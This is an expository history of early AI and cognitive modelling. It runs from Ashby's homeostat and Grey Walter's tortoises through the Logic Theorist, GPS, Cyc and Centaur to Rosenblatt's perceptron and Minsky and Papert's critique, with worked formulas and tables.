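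All the magnets therefore push on one another continuously. With some settings, the pushes cancel any disturbance, and a magnet that the operator knocks aside returns to the centre. With others, the pushes reinforce each other and the magnets swing away faster and faster.

Ashby's innovation was to have each unit change the settings of its own connections when its magnet has swung about 45 degrees. A relay closes, and a rotary switch in the unit moves to its next position, which has new settings that Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. If the magnet is still out of bounds two or three seconds later, the switch moves again, and it keeps moving until the machine reaches settings that bring the magnets back. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, so the machine has 25⁴ = 390,625 possible combinations.

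In one demonstration, Ashby fed the output of a single homeostat unit back into that unit and then reversed the connection. The magnet became unstable, and the switch moved once to a setting that happened to stabilise it. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. He also tried complications he had not thought of when he built the machine, such as joining two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. The homeostat reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place, and became unstable again when he removed it.

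If a mechanic connects an ordinary automatic pilot to the wing flaps the wrong way round, it will make every roll worse until the aircraft crashes. Ashby argued that a homeostat in its place would make the roll worse only until its switches began to move, and would then find a setting that levelled the plane.

Ashby said that his aim was "simply to copy the living brain", so he counted some of the homeostat's failures in its favour. For instance, it cannot avoid a danger that gives no warning, just as an animal cannot avoid a poison it cannot taste. This is weak evidence that the homeostat works like a brain, because almost any device that reacts to warnings will fail without one. Ashby also acknowledged that direct evidence of anything like the homeostat's switches in living nervous systems was "almost entirely lacking".

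### Grey Walter's tortoises

W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built his first "tortoises" at about the same time. According to Cordeschi, Walter regarded Ross as a forerunner. The tortoises were small three-wheeled robots with a plastic shell, a light sensor, a touch switch and two motors, one for driving and one for steering. In place of a brain, each had two vacuum tubes, which served as amplifiers and which Walter compared to two nerve cells.

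In the dark, the steering motor turned continuously and the tortoise wandered in loops. When the sensor picked up a moderate light, the steering stopped and the tortoise drove towards it. A very bright light made it turn away, so it circled a lamp instead of running into it. A bump against the shell made it alternately push and turn until it got free. As the batteries ran down, bright light stopped repelling it, and Walter used this to draw it into a lit hutch where it could recharge.

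Onlookers found the tortoises remarkably lifelike. In the best-known episode, a tortoise faced a mirror. It carried a small lamp that was on only while it was steering. When its sensor caught the lamp's reflection, the steering stopped and the lamp went out. With the reflection gone, the steering started again and the lamp came back on. This cycle made the tortoise flicker and jig in front of the mirror. Walter suggested that an observer who saw an animal do this might take it as a sign of self-awareness, but the wiring is a simpler explanation. The tortoises could not learn, and Walter built a separate circuit to imitate conditioning.

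### Why they did not grow into brains

Unlike the tortoises, the homeostat came with a theory of how a machine could acquire new behaviour without a designer. Ashby himself worked out why a bigger homeostat would not help.

One trouble was that it forgot. If it adapted to one situation and then to another, the second adaptation usually wiped out the first. A random setting might happen to suit both, but such settings are rare. Suppose that any setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in a given environment. The chance that it suits N environments is then 1 in 10^N. If the machine takes a second on average to adapt to one environment, the average wait for N of them is

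t = 10^N / 10 seconds

Three environments take 100 seconds, while twenty take 3.2 billion centuries. Faster switches hardly help, since a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only three more environments in the same time.

Adding units creates the same difficulty. In another of Ashby's examples, a system has a thousand variables, each with an even chance of settling in any one second. If they must all settle at the same moment, the average wait is 2^1000 seconds, or about 3 × 10^291 centuries. Ashby concluded that there is "no chance at all" for a magnified homeostat with as many parts as a brain. Jevons's logic piano had met the same kind of multiplication.

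Ashby also saw that the waits would add up instead of multiplying if the variables settled one after another, each staying settled while the next one searched. By his formula, a thousand variables would then take about 2,000 seconds. Crystals grow this way, one molecule after another. If all the variables searched at once and each kept what it found, the wait would be only seconds. But a machine made of completely separate parts cannot coordinate them the way a driver coordinates steering with changing gear. Ashby needed a machine whose parts would affect one another only some of the time.

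Ashby tried to build a multistable machine, the Dispersive and Multistable System (DAMS), from 100 valves connected at random. He hoped that partly independent groups would form among the valves, each able to find its own stable state. *DAMS (Dispersive and Multistable System)*, on ashby.info, reproduces his index cards about the machine. In one entry he wrote that "DAMS is too small to show multistability". Another records that he resumed work in August 1956 after neglecting the machine since March 1953, and in the last he wrote that DAMS "was built by an ignoramus".

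These machines belonged to cybernetics, a movement of the 1940s and 1950s that studied control and feedback in animals and machines together. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, says that historians usually attribute its collapse to outside causes such as lack of funding, but argues that it failed because of problems in its own theory. The homeostat gives his argument some support, because more money would have bought Ashby more units, and more units made the search longer. Ashby and the other builders also lacked data. Nobody in 1951 had a complete wiring diagram of any animal's nervous system, so they had to invent their wiring or leave it to chance.

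### What a working machine proves

The method of testing theories of behaviour by building machines outlasted the machines. Trying to build a theory can expose gaps that are hidden when it is stated only in words. Ross explained in 1938 that success would show that some kind of machine can produce the behaviour, but not that animals use the same mechanism, because very different machines can give the same result. He complained that people kept assuming otherwise.

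McCulloch and Pitts found that, for any behaviour their neural nets can produce, indefinitely many different nets produce it, so an observer cannot work out from an animal's behaviour how its neurons are connected.

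## The Logic Theorist, the General Problem Solver and Cyc

If behaviour does not reveal how neurons are connected, a researcher can instead look for the steps a person takes to solve a problem. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began doing this in the mid-1950s, using a computer at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation in California. They assumed only that computers and brains both manipulate symbols and that a program's elementary operations could work much like a brain's, not that computers and brains have similar parts.

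### Working backwards from a theorem

Their first program, the Logic Theorist, searched for proofs in the logic of "not", "or" and "implies". They tested it on chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, where Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had derived several dozen theorems from a few axioms.

A program could start from the axioms and derive everything that follows until the theorem turns up, but the number of statements grows so fast that this works only for the shortest proofs. The Logic Theorist started from the theorem instead and had three ways of working back from it:

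- **Substitution.** Look for an axiom or known theorem that turns into the goal when other expressions replace its variables.
- **Detachment.** To prove B, find a known statement "A implies B" and make A the new goal.
- **Chaining.** To prove "A implies C", find a known statement "A implies B" and make "B implies C" the new goal.

Suppose the goal is "p implies p", and the program already has the theorem "p implies (p or p)". Chaining leaves "(p or p) implies p" to prove. This is an axiom, so the proof is finished. Harder theorems led to goals within goals, and the program used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to choose which to try. A heuristic shortens the search but can miss a proof. *The Logic Theory Machine*, the RAND report that introduced the program, described its heuristics as similar to those researchers had observed in people.

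The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the chapter's first 52 theorems. It found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. But the logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program that proved all 52 in under five minutes without any heuristics, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*.

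Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted a theory of human thinking as well as a fast theorem prover, so Wang's result was not an embarrassment to them. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) argued that the program showed how simple mechanical processes could combine to solve problems, an ability many people had considered mysterious. At that stage they compared the program with people only in general terms.

### Means and ends

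Their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), allowed a closer comparison. It used means-ends analysis, comparing the current situation with the goal, picking a difference, and applying a rule that reduces that kind of difference. If the rule did not fit the situation, GPS could set a new goal of changing the situation so that the rule would fit.

*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reprints a record of the program working on a small logic puzzle. The program must turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" using a fixed list of rules.

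| Present expression | Difference from the goal | Rule that GPS applied |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P, then Q) | The two main parts are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of an "and" |
| (if not P, then Q) and R | The left part has "if" where the goal has "or" | Replace "if A, then B" with "not A, or B" |
| (P or Q) and R | The left part is in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of an "or" |
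| (Q or P) and R | None | |

In the second row, the rule turns "if not P, then Q" into "not not P, or Q", which is the same as "P or Q". Before choosing this rule, GPS tried one that converts between "or" and "and". That rule did not fit an "if", and GPS dropped it because making it fit looked no easier than the original problem.

Nothing in this procedure is specific to logic. With a different list of differences and rules, GPS also solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which both groups must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank.

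### Thinking aloud

Newell and Simon gave people logic puzzles of the same kind, with twelve rules, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. They then compared a transcript with the program's record step by step, a much stricter test than checking whether both reached the answer. In 1961 they concluded that GPS was a good first approximation to a theory of certain kinds of thinking.

The person and the program often chose the same rule for the same purpose. At one point, both chose rule 6, which exchanges "if" for "or", to change a sign. Newell and Simon reported that GPS explained everything the person did on the task, with five exceptions.

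Dreyfus discussed at length two differences between GPS and a human solver. One involved a rule that allowed the solver to take either half of an "and" statement. The person applied it to both halves at once, while GPS considered each half separately. Newell and Simon suggested that the person might have gone through the two cases silently and reported them together.

The other exception was harder to explain that way. The person stopped, decided that an earlier use of rule 6 should have covered only the left-hand side, and went back to correct it. GPS applied the rule to the expression it had reached. Newell and Simon admitted that the person was using some mechanism that GPS lacked, and thought that giving the program a little hindsight about its own actions might supply it. Dreyfus replied that a program rechecking every past step would be hopelessly slow, so the person must have had some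 selective way of noticing which step was wrong.

Another problem was that GPS recorded many steps that the person never mentioned. Newell and Simon assumed that people took such steps without commenting on them or being aware of them. This is possible, but it means that a step missing from the transcript could hardly ever count against the theory.

### Dreyfus's objections

Brey (2001) recounts that RAND recruited Dreyfus, through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to evaluate Newell and Simon's program. Dreyfus concluded that their research was on the wrong track. He saw the mismatches as signs of a kind of thinking that does not consist of separate steps.

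Dreyfus's best example comes from a transcript Simon had used, of a chess player choosing a move. The player first notices that one of the opponent's rooks is undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and only then works through possible moves and replies, which he called "counting out". He thought that the player zeroed in through a vague awareness of the whole board, which made one area look promising, rather than through rapid, unconscious counting out. If an unconscious search was good enough to find the rook, he asked, why did it not carry on to the best move? And if it was not good enough, why would the player switch to a slow, conscious version of it?

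The dilemma is less troublesome than Dreyfus thought. A fast process might be good at spotting undefended pieces and bad at following long sequences of moves, which would give a player a reason to switch. But he was right that GPS had nothing corresponding to the first process.

Dreyfus saw the same kind of gap in other areas. People use context to settle the meaning of an ambiguous word, recognise a family resemblance even when no single feature is common to the whole family, and see what is essential in a problem before they start on it. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a planning program that ignored minor details, solved a simplified version of the puzzle, and used that solution as a guide. The programmers had decided in advance which eight of the twelve rules were essential, and Dreyfus argued that this sorting was the part that required insight.

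He inferred that the field had succeeded early on problems where counting out is feasible, and had then stagnated because the remaining problems were of a different kind. He thought significant progress on those would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the brain.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, replied on behalf of the researchers in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He thought Dreyfus's facts were almost always wrong and that Dreyfus treated the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. He also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s, without asking what a machine a million times as large might do.

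Papert also rejected the charge of stagnation. Dreyfus had emphasized a chess program that lost to a ten-year-old in 1960, but Papert pointed out that its programmers had not finished debugging it, and that a later program beat Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press. Papert thought how chess feels to the player was irrelevant to what a machine could do. He added that it does not even reveal much about the brain, since a person looking at a clear blue sky sees no sign of the separate cells in the retina.

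Papert's argument about machines was stronger than Dreyfus's. Even if people do not count out, some other procedure might reach the same results, and trained networks on digital computers later did much of what Dreyfus had thought they could not do. But GPS was also a theory of how people think, and Papert's points about bigger computers and better algorithms do not explain why the person in the transcript went back to correct rule 6. Dreyfus overstated this part of his case too. He compared the five exceptions to five objects that disobey the law of falling bodies, which is too strict a standard for what Newell and Simon had called a first approximation.

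### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

The Science Research Council, which funded much of Britain's university research, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an outsider's opinion of artificial intelligence. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he approved of practical automation and of computer models of the nervous system, but thought that the work in between, on general problem solving and robots, had failed.

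He singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. If a solver has n choices at each step, there are n^r different paths of r steps. With twelve choices, like the twelve rules in Newell and Simon's puzzles, the numbers are:

| Steps | Paths | Time at a million paths a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 5 | 248,832 | A quarter of a second |
| 10 | 61,917,364,224 | 17 hours |
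| 15 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 490 years |

The same multiplication of possibilities had already made larger versions of Jevons's logic piano and Ashby's homeostat impractical, and a faster computer helps just as little here.

Lighthill did not think heuristics, the obvious remedy, could make a general problem-solving program work. In his view, a heuristic works because it contains what people have learned about a particular type of problem. The best chess programs of 1972 played like an experienced county club player, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had written the formula for judging positions. The computer contributed speed and reliability. Programs therefore did well in narrow areas where programmers had supplied a lot of knowledge, while a program that could solve problems of every kind seemed "as remote as ever".

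Lighthill applied the same reasoning to Terry Winograd's program, the most admired of the time, which could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table and obey orders to move them. The program needed a large computer, conversed slowly and dealt only with this very small world. Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending its methods to a much bigger world.

The Council published several replies alongside the report. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland answered that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and were studying precisely how to get round it. He did not mind that people supplied the heuristics, because learning how to express knowledge in a usable form was itself a scientific result. He considered it an open question whether heuristics could cope with very large bodies of knowledge, and called Lighthill's doubts almost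 an act of faith. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh research group, complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill but thought that a few general principles for using heuristics might exist.

John McCarthy, who led much of the American work, made the same point about the explosion in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He also argued that Lighthill had missed the field's real subject, which was the structure of information and of problems, regardless of who or what solves them. But he conceded that some researchers had been too optimistic about general heuristics for proving theorems. He also conceded that others, including the inventors of GPS, had believed any problem would fit their scheme and had published predictions based on that belief. McCarthy himself had bet £250 that chess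 programs would improve enough by 1978, and he lost.

Lighthill's report caused a severe loss of confidence in British AI that lasted almost a decade. He was right that the number of possibilities in an exhaustive search grows explosively. But this did not show that general programs were out of reach, because he had no proof that people would always have to write the heuristics themselves. Sutherland did admit that nobody knew how to make a program create its own. Lighthill was also right that it was unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century.

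### Soar and ACT-R

Newell continued to look for a single theory of thinking. McCarthy's list of over-general schemes had ended with the "production" systems of Carnegie Mellon University, where Newell and Simon worked. A production is a rule of the form "if the situation is like this, do that". Two programs that grew out of this work, Soar and ACT-R, became the best-known cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of mechanisms that is supposed to underlie all of a person's thinking.

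Newell developed Soar in the early 1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. At each step, its rules propose actions and assign preferences among them. If the rules leave no clear choice, Soar creates a subgoal to resolve this impasse. On the puzzle above, it might simulate applying two logic rules to see which one helps. Unlike GPS, Soar then stores the result as a new rule, a process called chunking, so that it can act immediately the next time.

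The psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R, also at Carnegie Mellon. Anderson (1993) still regarded means-ends analysis as the main structure of human thought, but argued that research on problem solving would have done better if it had made use of theories of learning. In ACT-R, a fact in memory becomes easier to retrieve the more often and the more recently the person has used it. The usual formula for this basic level of activation is

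B = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + …)

where each t is the time since one of the occasions on which the person used the fact. Retrieval time is proportional to e^(−B). Suppose that someone used one fact 4 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago. The sum is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. For another fact, used only once, 100 seconds ago, it is 0.1. If nothing else differs, the second fact takes six times as long to retrieve.

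Formulas like this let researchers check ACT-R against response times and errors as well as against what people say. A model that gives the right answer too quickly fails the test. This improved on the transcripts, which captured almost nothing of the steps people took silently. But the modeller still writes most of the rules for each task and can adjust them and the parameters until the results fit, so a good match is much stronger evidence when the modeller predicted it in advance. Neither architecture specifies neurons or their connections.

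### Cyc

An architecture still needs knowledge to reason with. Dreyfus's list of obstacles to intelligent programs had included the endless supply of facts that people draw on. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat decided to have people write those facts down.

Lenat had earlier built programs that made discoveries by applying heuristics. They did well at first but then stopped finding anything new, which convinced him that they needed a broad base of common sense. He started the Cyc project to build one. Lenat (1995) gives examples of its contents: nobody eats while asleep, a person's nose is normally visible but the heart is not, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias leave out such statements because every reader already knows them.

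Cyc's staff translated the statements into a formal logical language, and an inference engine derived conclusions from them. Once Cyc had gained enough common sense this way, Lenat expected it to learn by reading ordinary text and eventually by doing its own experiments.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules. Cyc had about a million assertions by the mid-1990s and over 24 million by 2017. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) reports that it eventually reached about 30 million, after 2,000 person-years of work and at a cost of $200 million, or a little under seven dollars per assertion. The expected take-off never happened, even though Cyc had more than a hundred times as many assertions as the number of rules Lenat first estimated. Rules and assertions may not be quite equivalent, however.

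Cyc found paying customers. Lenat moved the project into its own company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) reported that the company had 54 employees and sold services mainly to pay for the knowledge base. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that banks and financial firms were using Cyc to look for investment insights and insider trading. In one potential case, an organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier. Cyc applied the rule that people who sit next to each other know each other, and flagged the connection.

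The example shows why hand-written common sense is useful. A program could not interpret the chart without the rule, yet the rule is too obvious for anyone to put in a financial database. The example also shows why the work spread slowly. For each new customer, the staff had to interview experts and read documents before Cyc could be useful.

Opinions of Cyc differ sharply. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), a profile of Lenat, quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI." Liu also considers it a failure and adds that Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse, since there is still no public evidence that Cyc has general intelligence.

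The psychologist Gary Marcus is more sympathetic. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, he credited Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argued that Cyc, unlike language models, can display every step of its reasoning and let people check where each piece of knowledge came from. They also wrote that Cyc reasons in real time in a highly expressive logic, whereas most symbolic programs use a simpler one to gain speed. They proposed combining language models with a system like Cyc, which would supply the formal reasoning.

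These views are partly compatible, since a program can be useful to a bank without being progress toward an artificial mind. But Lenat had promised more than a useful program. He expected a large enough store of hand-written knowledge to start growing by itself, and Cyc failed by that standard. Its traceable reasoning is a better argument for using it as a component of other systems than for continuing the original plan.

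### Centaur

Newell and Simon tried to explain a person's choices by writing down the steps that led to them. Marcel Binz and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They created a model called Centaur by taking Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and training it further on records of people's choices in psychology experiments.

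The records came from 160 experiments on gambling, memory, learning and other tasks, in which more than 60,000 participants made over 10 million choices. Binz and colleagues turned each session into plain text, with the instructions followed by what the participant saw and did on every trial. They then trained Centaur to predict only the participants' choices in this text.

They then tested Centaur on participants whose records they had kept out of the training data. It gave the choice each person made a geometric mean probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, altered its structure, or used a type of task missing from the training data. After the extra training, the model's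 internal activity was also better at predicting people's brain scans, even though the training data included no scans.

Critics objected that none of this shows that Centaur reaches its choices the way people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested it on tasks where human limits are well known, and it exceeded them. People can usually repeat about seven digits from memory, but Centaur could repeat as many as 256. When tested on reaction times, it could produce times of one millisecond, which is impossible for a person.

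Another objection is that, in the main test, Centaur is given everything the person has done so far and has to predict only the next choice. Someone who has picked the left-hand option nine times in a row will probably pick it again, and a model can learn this without representing any reason for it. When Namazova and colleagues, in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), made Centaur play through whole experiments on its own, so that its later choices depended on its own earlier ones, its behaviour diverged systematically from people's.

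Binz and colleagues have a partial answer, because they also used Centaur to improve a theory that people can read. They took an experiment in which participants chose between two products using expert ratings, and looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly but a simple model of the person's strategy got wrong. These cases suggested what the simple model was missing. Once revised, it predicted the choices about as well as Centaur, and its steps were explicit enough to test against people, as Newell and Simon had tested GPS.

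## Cell-assembly tests and the perceptron

While Newell and Simon were writing programs that followed rules, other researchers used computers to simulate networks of neurons. They wanted networks that would learn from experience, which McCulloch and Pitts's fixed nets could not do.

### Hebb's theory on an IBM computer

In 1949 the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them gets stronger. Neurons that often fire together should then bind into a group, which he called a cell assembly. *The influence of Cajal and Lorente de Nó on Donald O. Hebb's neuropsychological theory* explains that Hebb needed a way for the brain to retain a stimulus after it ended. Activity circulating in an assembly would do this, and a chain of assemblies activating one another would be a train of ideas.

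Hebb had argued all this only in words, so it was hard to tell whether a real network would behave as he said. Nathaniel Rochester and John Holland set out to test this at IBM, where engineers were building the company's first commercial computer, the 701. Holland told Husbands, in *An Interview with John Holland*, that the engineers worked on the prototype by day and he ran neural nets on it at night. Rochester had persuaded the laboratory's director that such unusual programs were a good test of the machine. He and Holland also went to Montreal at least six or seven times to consult Hebb.

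With Lois Haibt and William Duda, they tested two models. The first followed Hebb's assumptions, and no assemblies formed. The second drew on a revision by Hebb's colleague Peter Milner.

Milner (1957), in *The Cell Assembly*, compared Hebb's network to a nuclear reactor. A reactor runs steadily if each atom that splits causes, on average, one more to split, and activity in a network stays level if each neuron that fires makes one other fire. But a neuron usually needs several inputs at about the same time, so each cell is more effective when many others are also firing. A slight rise in activity therefore grows until every neuron is firing as fast as it can, and a slight fall continues until none are firing. Such a network can only be "full on" or "full off", and neither state can represent a particular thing.

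Milner added inhibition to stop activity from growing without limit. Suppose each cell can fire ten others. In his network, each firing cell also excites short-range inhibitory cells that silence its neighbours, so as activity spreads, more impulses arrive at silenced cells. When only one impulse in ten succeeds, each cell fires 10 × 0.1 = 1 other and the growth stops. Any further rise in activity increases inhibition, which brings activity back down. Milner also assumed that a firing cell largely escapes the inhibition it causes, so the same group can keep re-exciting itself until its cells tire and another group takes over. Finally, he assumed that an input too weak to fire a cell leaves it easier to fire for many seconds, so one assembly could make the next easier to activate.

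*Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain* (Rochester, Holland and colleagues, 1956) reported that assemblies did form from an unorganised network simulated on IBM's later 704 computer. The assemblies grew and split, and the network had a plausible mechanism for short-term memory. But the assemblies did "not yet act just as the theory requires".

The work exposed a gap in Hebb's theory. He had left out inhibition because many physiologists of the 1940s doubted that it existed, but by 1957 they generally accepted it. Milner's other additions were less secure. He called some purely hypothetical and had to assume that the relevant quantities had whatever values would keep the network stable. Theorists are still working on cell assemblies, as Dabagia (2025) does in *Emergent Assembly-Based Computation in a Model of the Brain*.

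### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, also wanted to explain memory, but he started with a simpler network. Most theorists of the time specified a task exactly and then designed a net to perform it. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), Rosenblatt objected that this required a full description of an animal's behaviour, which nobody had for any species. It also required exact wiring, and in some designs a single wrong connection would stop the net from working. He preferred to specify only the general plan of a network, leave the details to chance, and find out what it could learn. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran 1991) quotes Rosenblatt's colleague David Block, who thought that genes were unlikely to specify each of the brain's 10^13 connections.

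In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) described a network with a "retina" of sensory units, which are on or off depending on the picture. Random connections, some excitatory and some inhibitory, run from the retina to a set of association units. An association unit fires if the excitation it receives minus the inhibition reaches its threshold. The association units drive response units, which give the answer.

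Random wiring works better than one might expect. Suppose each association unit has three excitatory connections from random points on the retina, no inhibitory ones, and a threshold of two. If a picture lights 30% of the retina, the chance that a given unit fires is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22

About a fifth of the units therefore respond. A second picture that lights mostly the same points will fire many of the same units, so what the network learns about one picture carries over to the other. But similarity depends on overlap, so this simple version will treat a letter as new if it moves to a position on the retina that shares hardly any points with the old one.

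Learning takes place between the association units and the response units. In the 1958 versions, association units gained strength through being active. The rule now known as the perceptron rule changes the connections only when the answer is wrong. Let x_i be 1 if association unit i fires and 0 if it does not, and let w_i be the weight, or strength, of its connection to the response unit. The response unit gives the output y = 1 if

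w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n ≥ θ

where θ is its threshold, and y = 0 otherwise. If the correct answer is d, the trainer makes these changes:

new w_i = w_i + η(d − y)x_i

new θ = θ − η(d − y)

The constant η sets the size of each step. Suppose there are three association units, a picture fires units 1 and 3, the correct answer is 1, and η is 0.1.

| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Weighted sum | Threshold | Output |
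|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 (wrong) |
| After | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 (right) |

The second weight stays the same because unit 2 was silent and didn't contribute to the mistake. A correction for one picture can spoil the answer to another, so the trainer has to go through the pictures repeatedly. A convergence theorem in Rosenblatt's book states that if any set of weights gives the right answer for every picture, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. The theorem does not apply if no such set exists.

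### The Mark I and the newspapers

Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network* dates the perceptron's first public demonstration to 7 July 1958, at the United States Weather Bureau in Washington. The perceptron had no special hardware yet and ran as a simulation on a five-ton IBM 704. In the demonstration, the perceptron learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

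The engineers Charles Wightman and Francis Martin later built most of the hardware. The Mark I perceptron had a 20-by-20 grid of photocells as its retina, 512 association units and eight response units. Its weights were the positions of variable resistors, which electric motors turned during training. It learned to recognise simple shapes and printed letters.

The press was more excited than this warranted. Rosenblatt complained that reporters had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited a Tulsa headline about a Frankenstein monster and a Navy robot that thinks. People also took "Perceptron" for the name of a single machine, and asked him how Perceptron was performing that day.

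But Rosenblatt's own claims were bold. He told *The New Yorker* in 1958 that digital computers lacked creativity, whereas a perceptron formed concepts that no human had prepared for it. A year later he called it the first machine "capable of having original ideas" (quoted in Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*). He was claiming for his machine the ability to originate things that Lovelace had denied to Babbage's engine. Nobody chose the Mark I's final weights, but in error-correction training a person still had to supply the right answers.

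By 1962 Rosenblatt was more careful, describing the perceptron as "first and foremost a brain model", and an incomplete one, rather than a device for recognising patterns. Journalists were responsible for the monster image, but they did not invent the idea that the machine was creative.

### Exclusive-or

Some tasks have no correct set of weights. The simplest is exclusive-or, in which the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the two inputs connect directly to a response unit with weights w₁ and w₂. The unit has to meet four conditions:

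| Input 1 | Input 2 | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training can't find them however long it lasts.

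An extra unit that fires only when both inputs are on, with a weight of −2, removes the difficulty. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and θ = 1, the sum is 1 when one input is on and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are, so the output is correct in every case. Rosenblatt's perceptron could compute exclusive-or if one of its association units happened to have the right connections, but it could not learn those connections, because the learning rule changed only the last layer of weights. This is why later writers call it a single-layer perceptron, although Rosenblatt counted three layers of units.

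### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what a perceptron can compute if its association units are fixed. One problem they studied was parity, or whether the number of lit points is odd or even. Exclusive-or is parity for two points. They proved that computing parity requires at least one association unit connected to every point on the retina, so a perceptron with the Mark I's 400 photocells would need a unit wired to all 400. They also studied connectedness, or whether all the lit points form a single piece, and proved that no fixed limit on the number of points connected to each unit will work for retinas of every size.

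These results are correct, and a better learning rule could not overcome these limits, because the results concern whether suitable weights exist at all. They do not apply to networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Such networks can compute parity, as can chains of McCulloch and Pitts's gates, but the designer of those chains has to choose the connections. It was not yet known whether a network could learn them.

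Minsky and Papert offered only an opinion on that question. They wrote that they had found no interesting class of multilayer machine, apart from one that amounted to two layers of perceptrons. They also called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". Dreyfus and Dreyfus complain that this led readers to think the question was settled, and that the book's mathematics ignored Rosenblatt's own work on multilayer machines.

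Rosenblatt's 1962 book has several chapters on multilayer networks and a section on "back-propagating" error correction. *Collected Technical Papers, Volume 2* (Rosenblatt, 1963) includes a paper by Harry Kesten on convergence in adaptive four-layer perceptrons. But Rosenblatt never found a method for training several layers that worked well enough to answer Minsky and Papert's doubts.

### Why the work stopped

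By 1970, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, perceptron research had shrunk to a few isolated, underfunded efforts. Rosenblatt lost his funding and had trouble getting published. The proof does not fully explain this decline, because it covered only one-layer perceptrons and gave researchers no reason to stop studying those with two layers.

Perceptron results were already poor before the book came out. Minsky and Papert wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, which usually did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse as the tasks got harder. Minsky and Papert were not neutral, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus, who sympathised with Rosenblatt, also say that telling horizontal lines from vertical ones took an immense amount of calculation, while symbolic programs seemed to prove theorems easily.

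Learning was also out of fashion long before 1969. Holland recalled that within a year or so of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, the field had set aside ideas about adaptation. He suggested several reasons, including the prestige of symbolic logic, the eloquence of Minsky and McCarthy, and perhaps the lack of a forceful advocate for adaptation. He was recalling events from fifty years earlier, and the last reason fits poorly with Rosenblatt's publicity.

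Funding also mattered. Minsky and Papert's laboratory was competing with the perceptron projects for support when they began circulating drafts of the book in about 1965. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* notes that Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, which funded Rosenblatt, contrasted its support with the much larger sums the defence research agency ARPA gave to symbolic AI. Poor results do less damage to a well-funded field. Lighthill's report was just as discouraging about symbolic AI, but American researchers continued their work.

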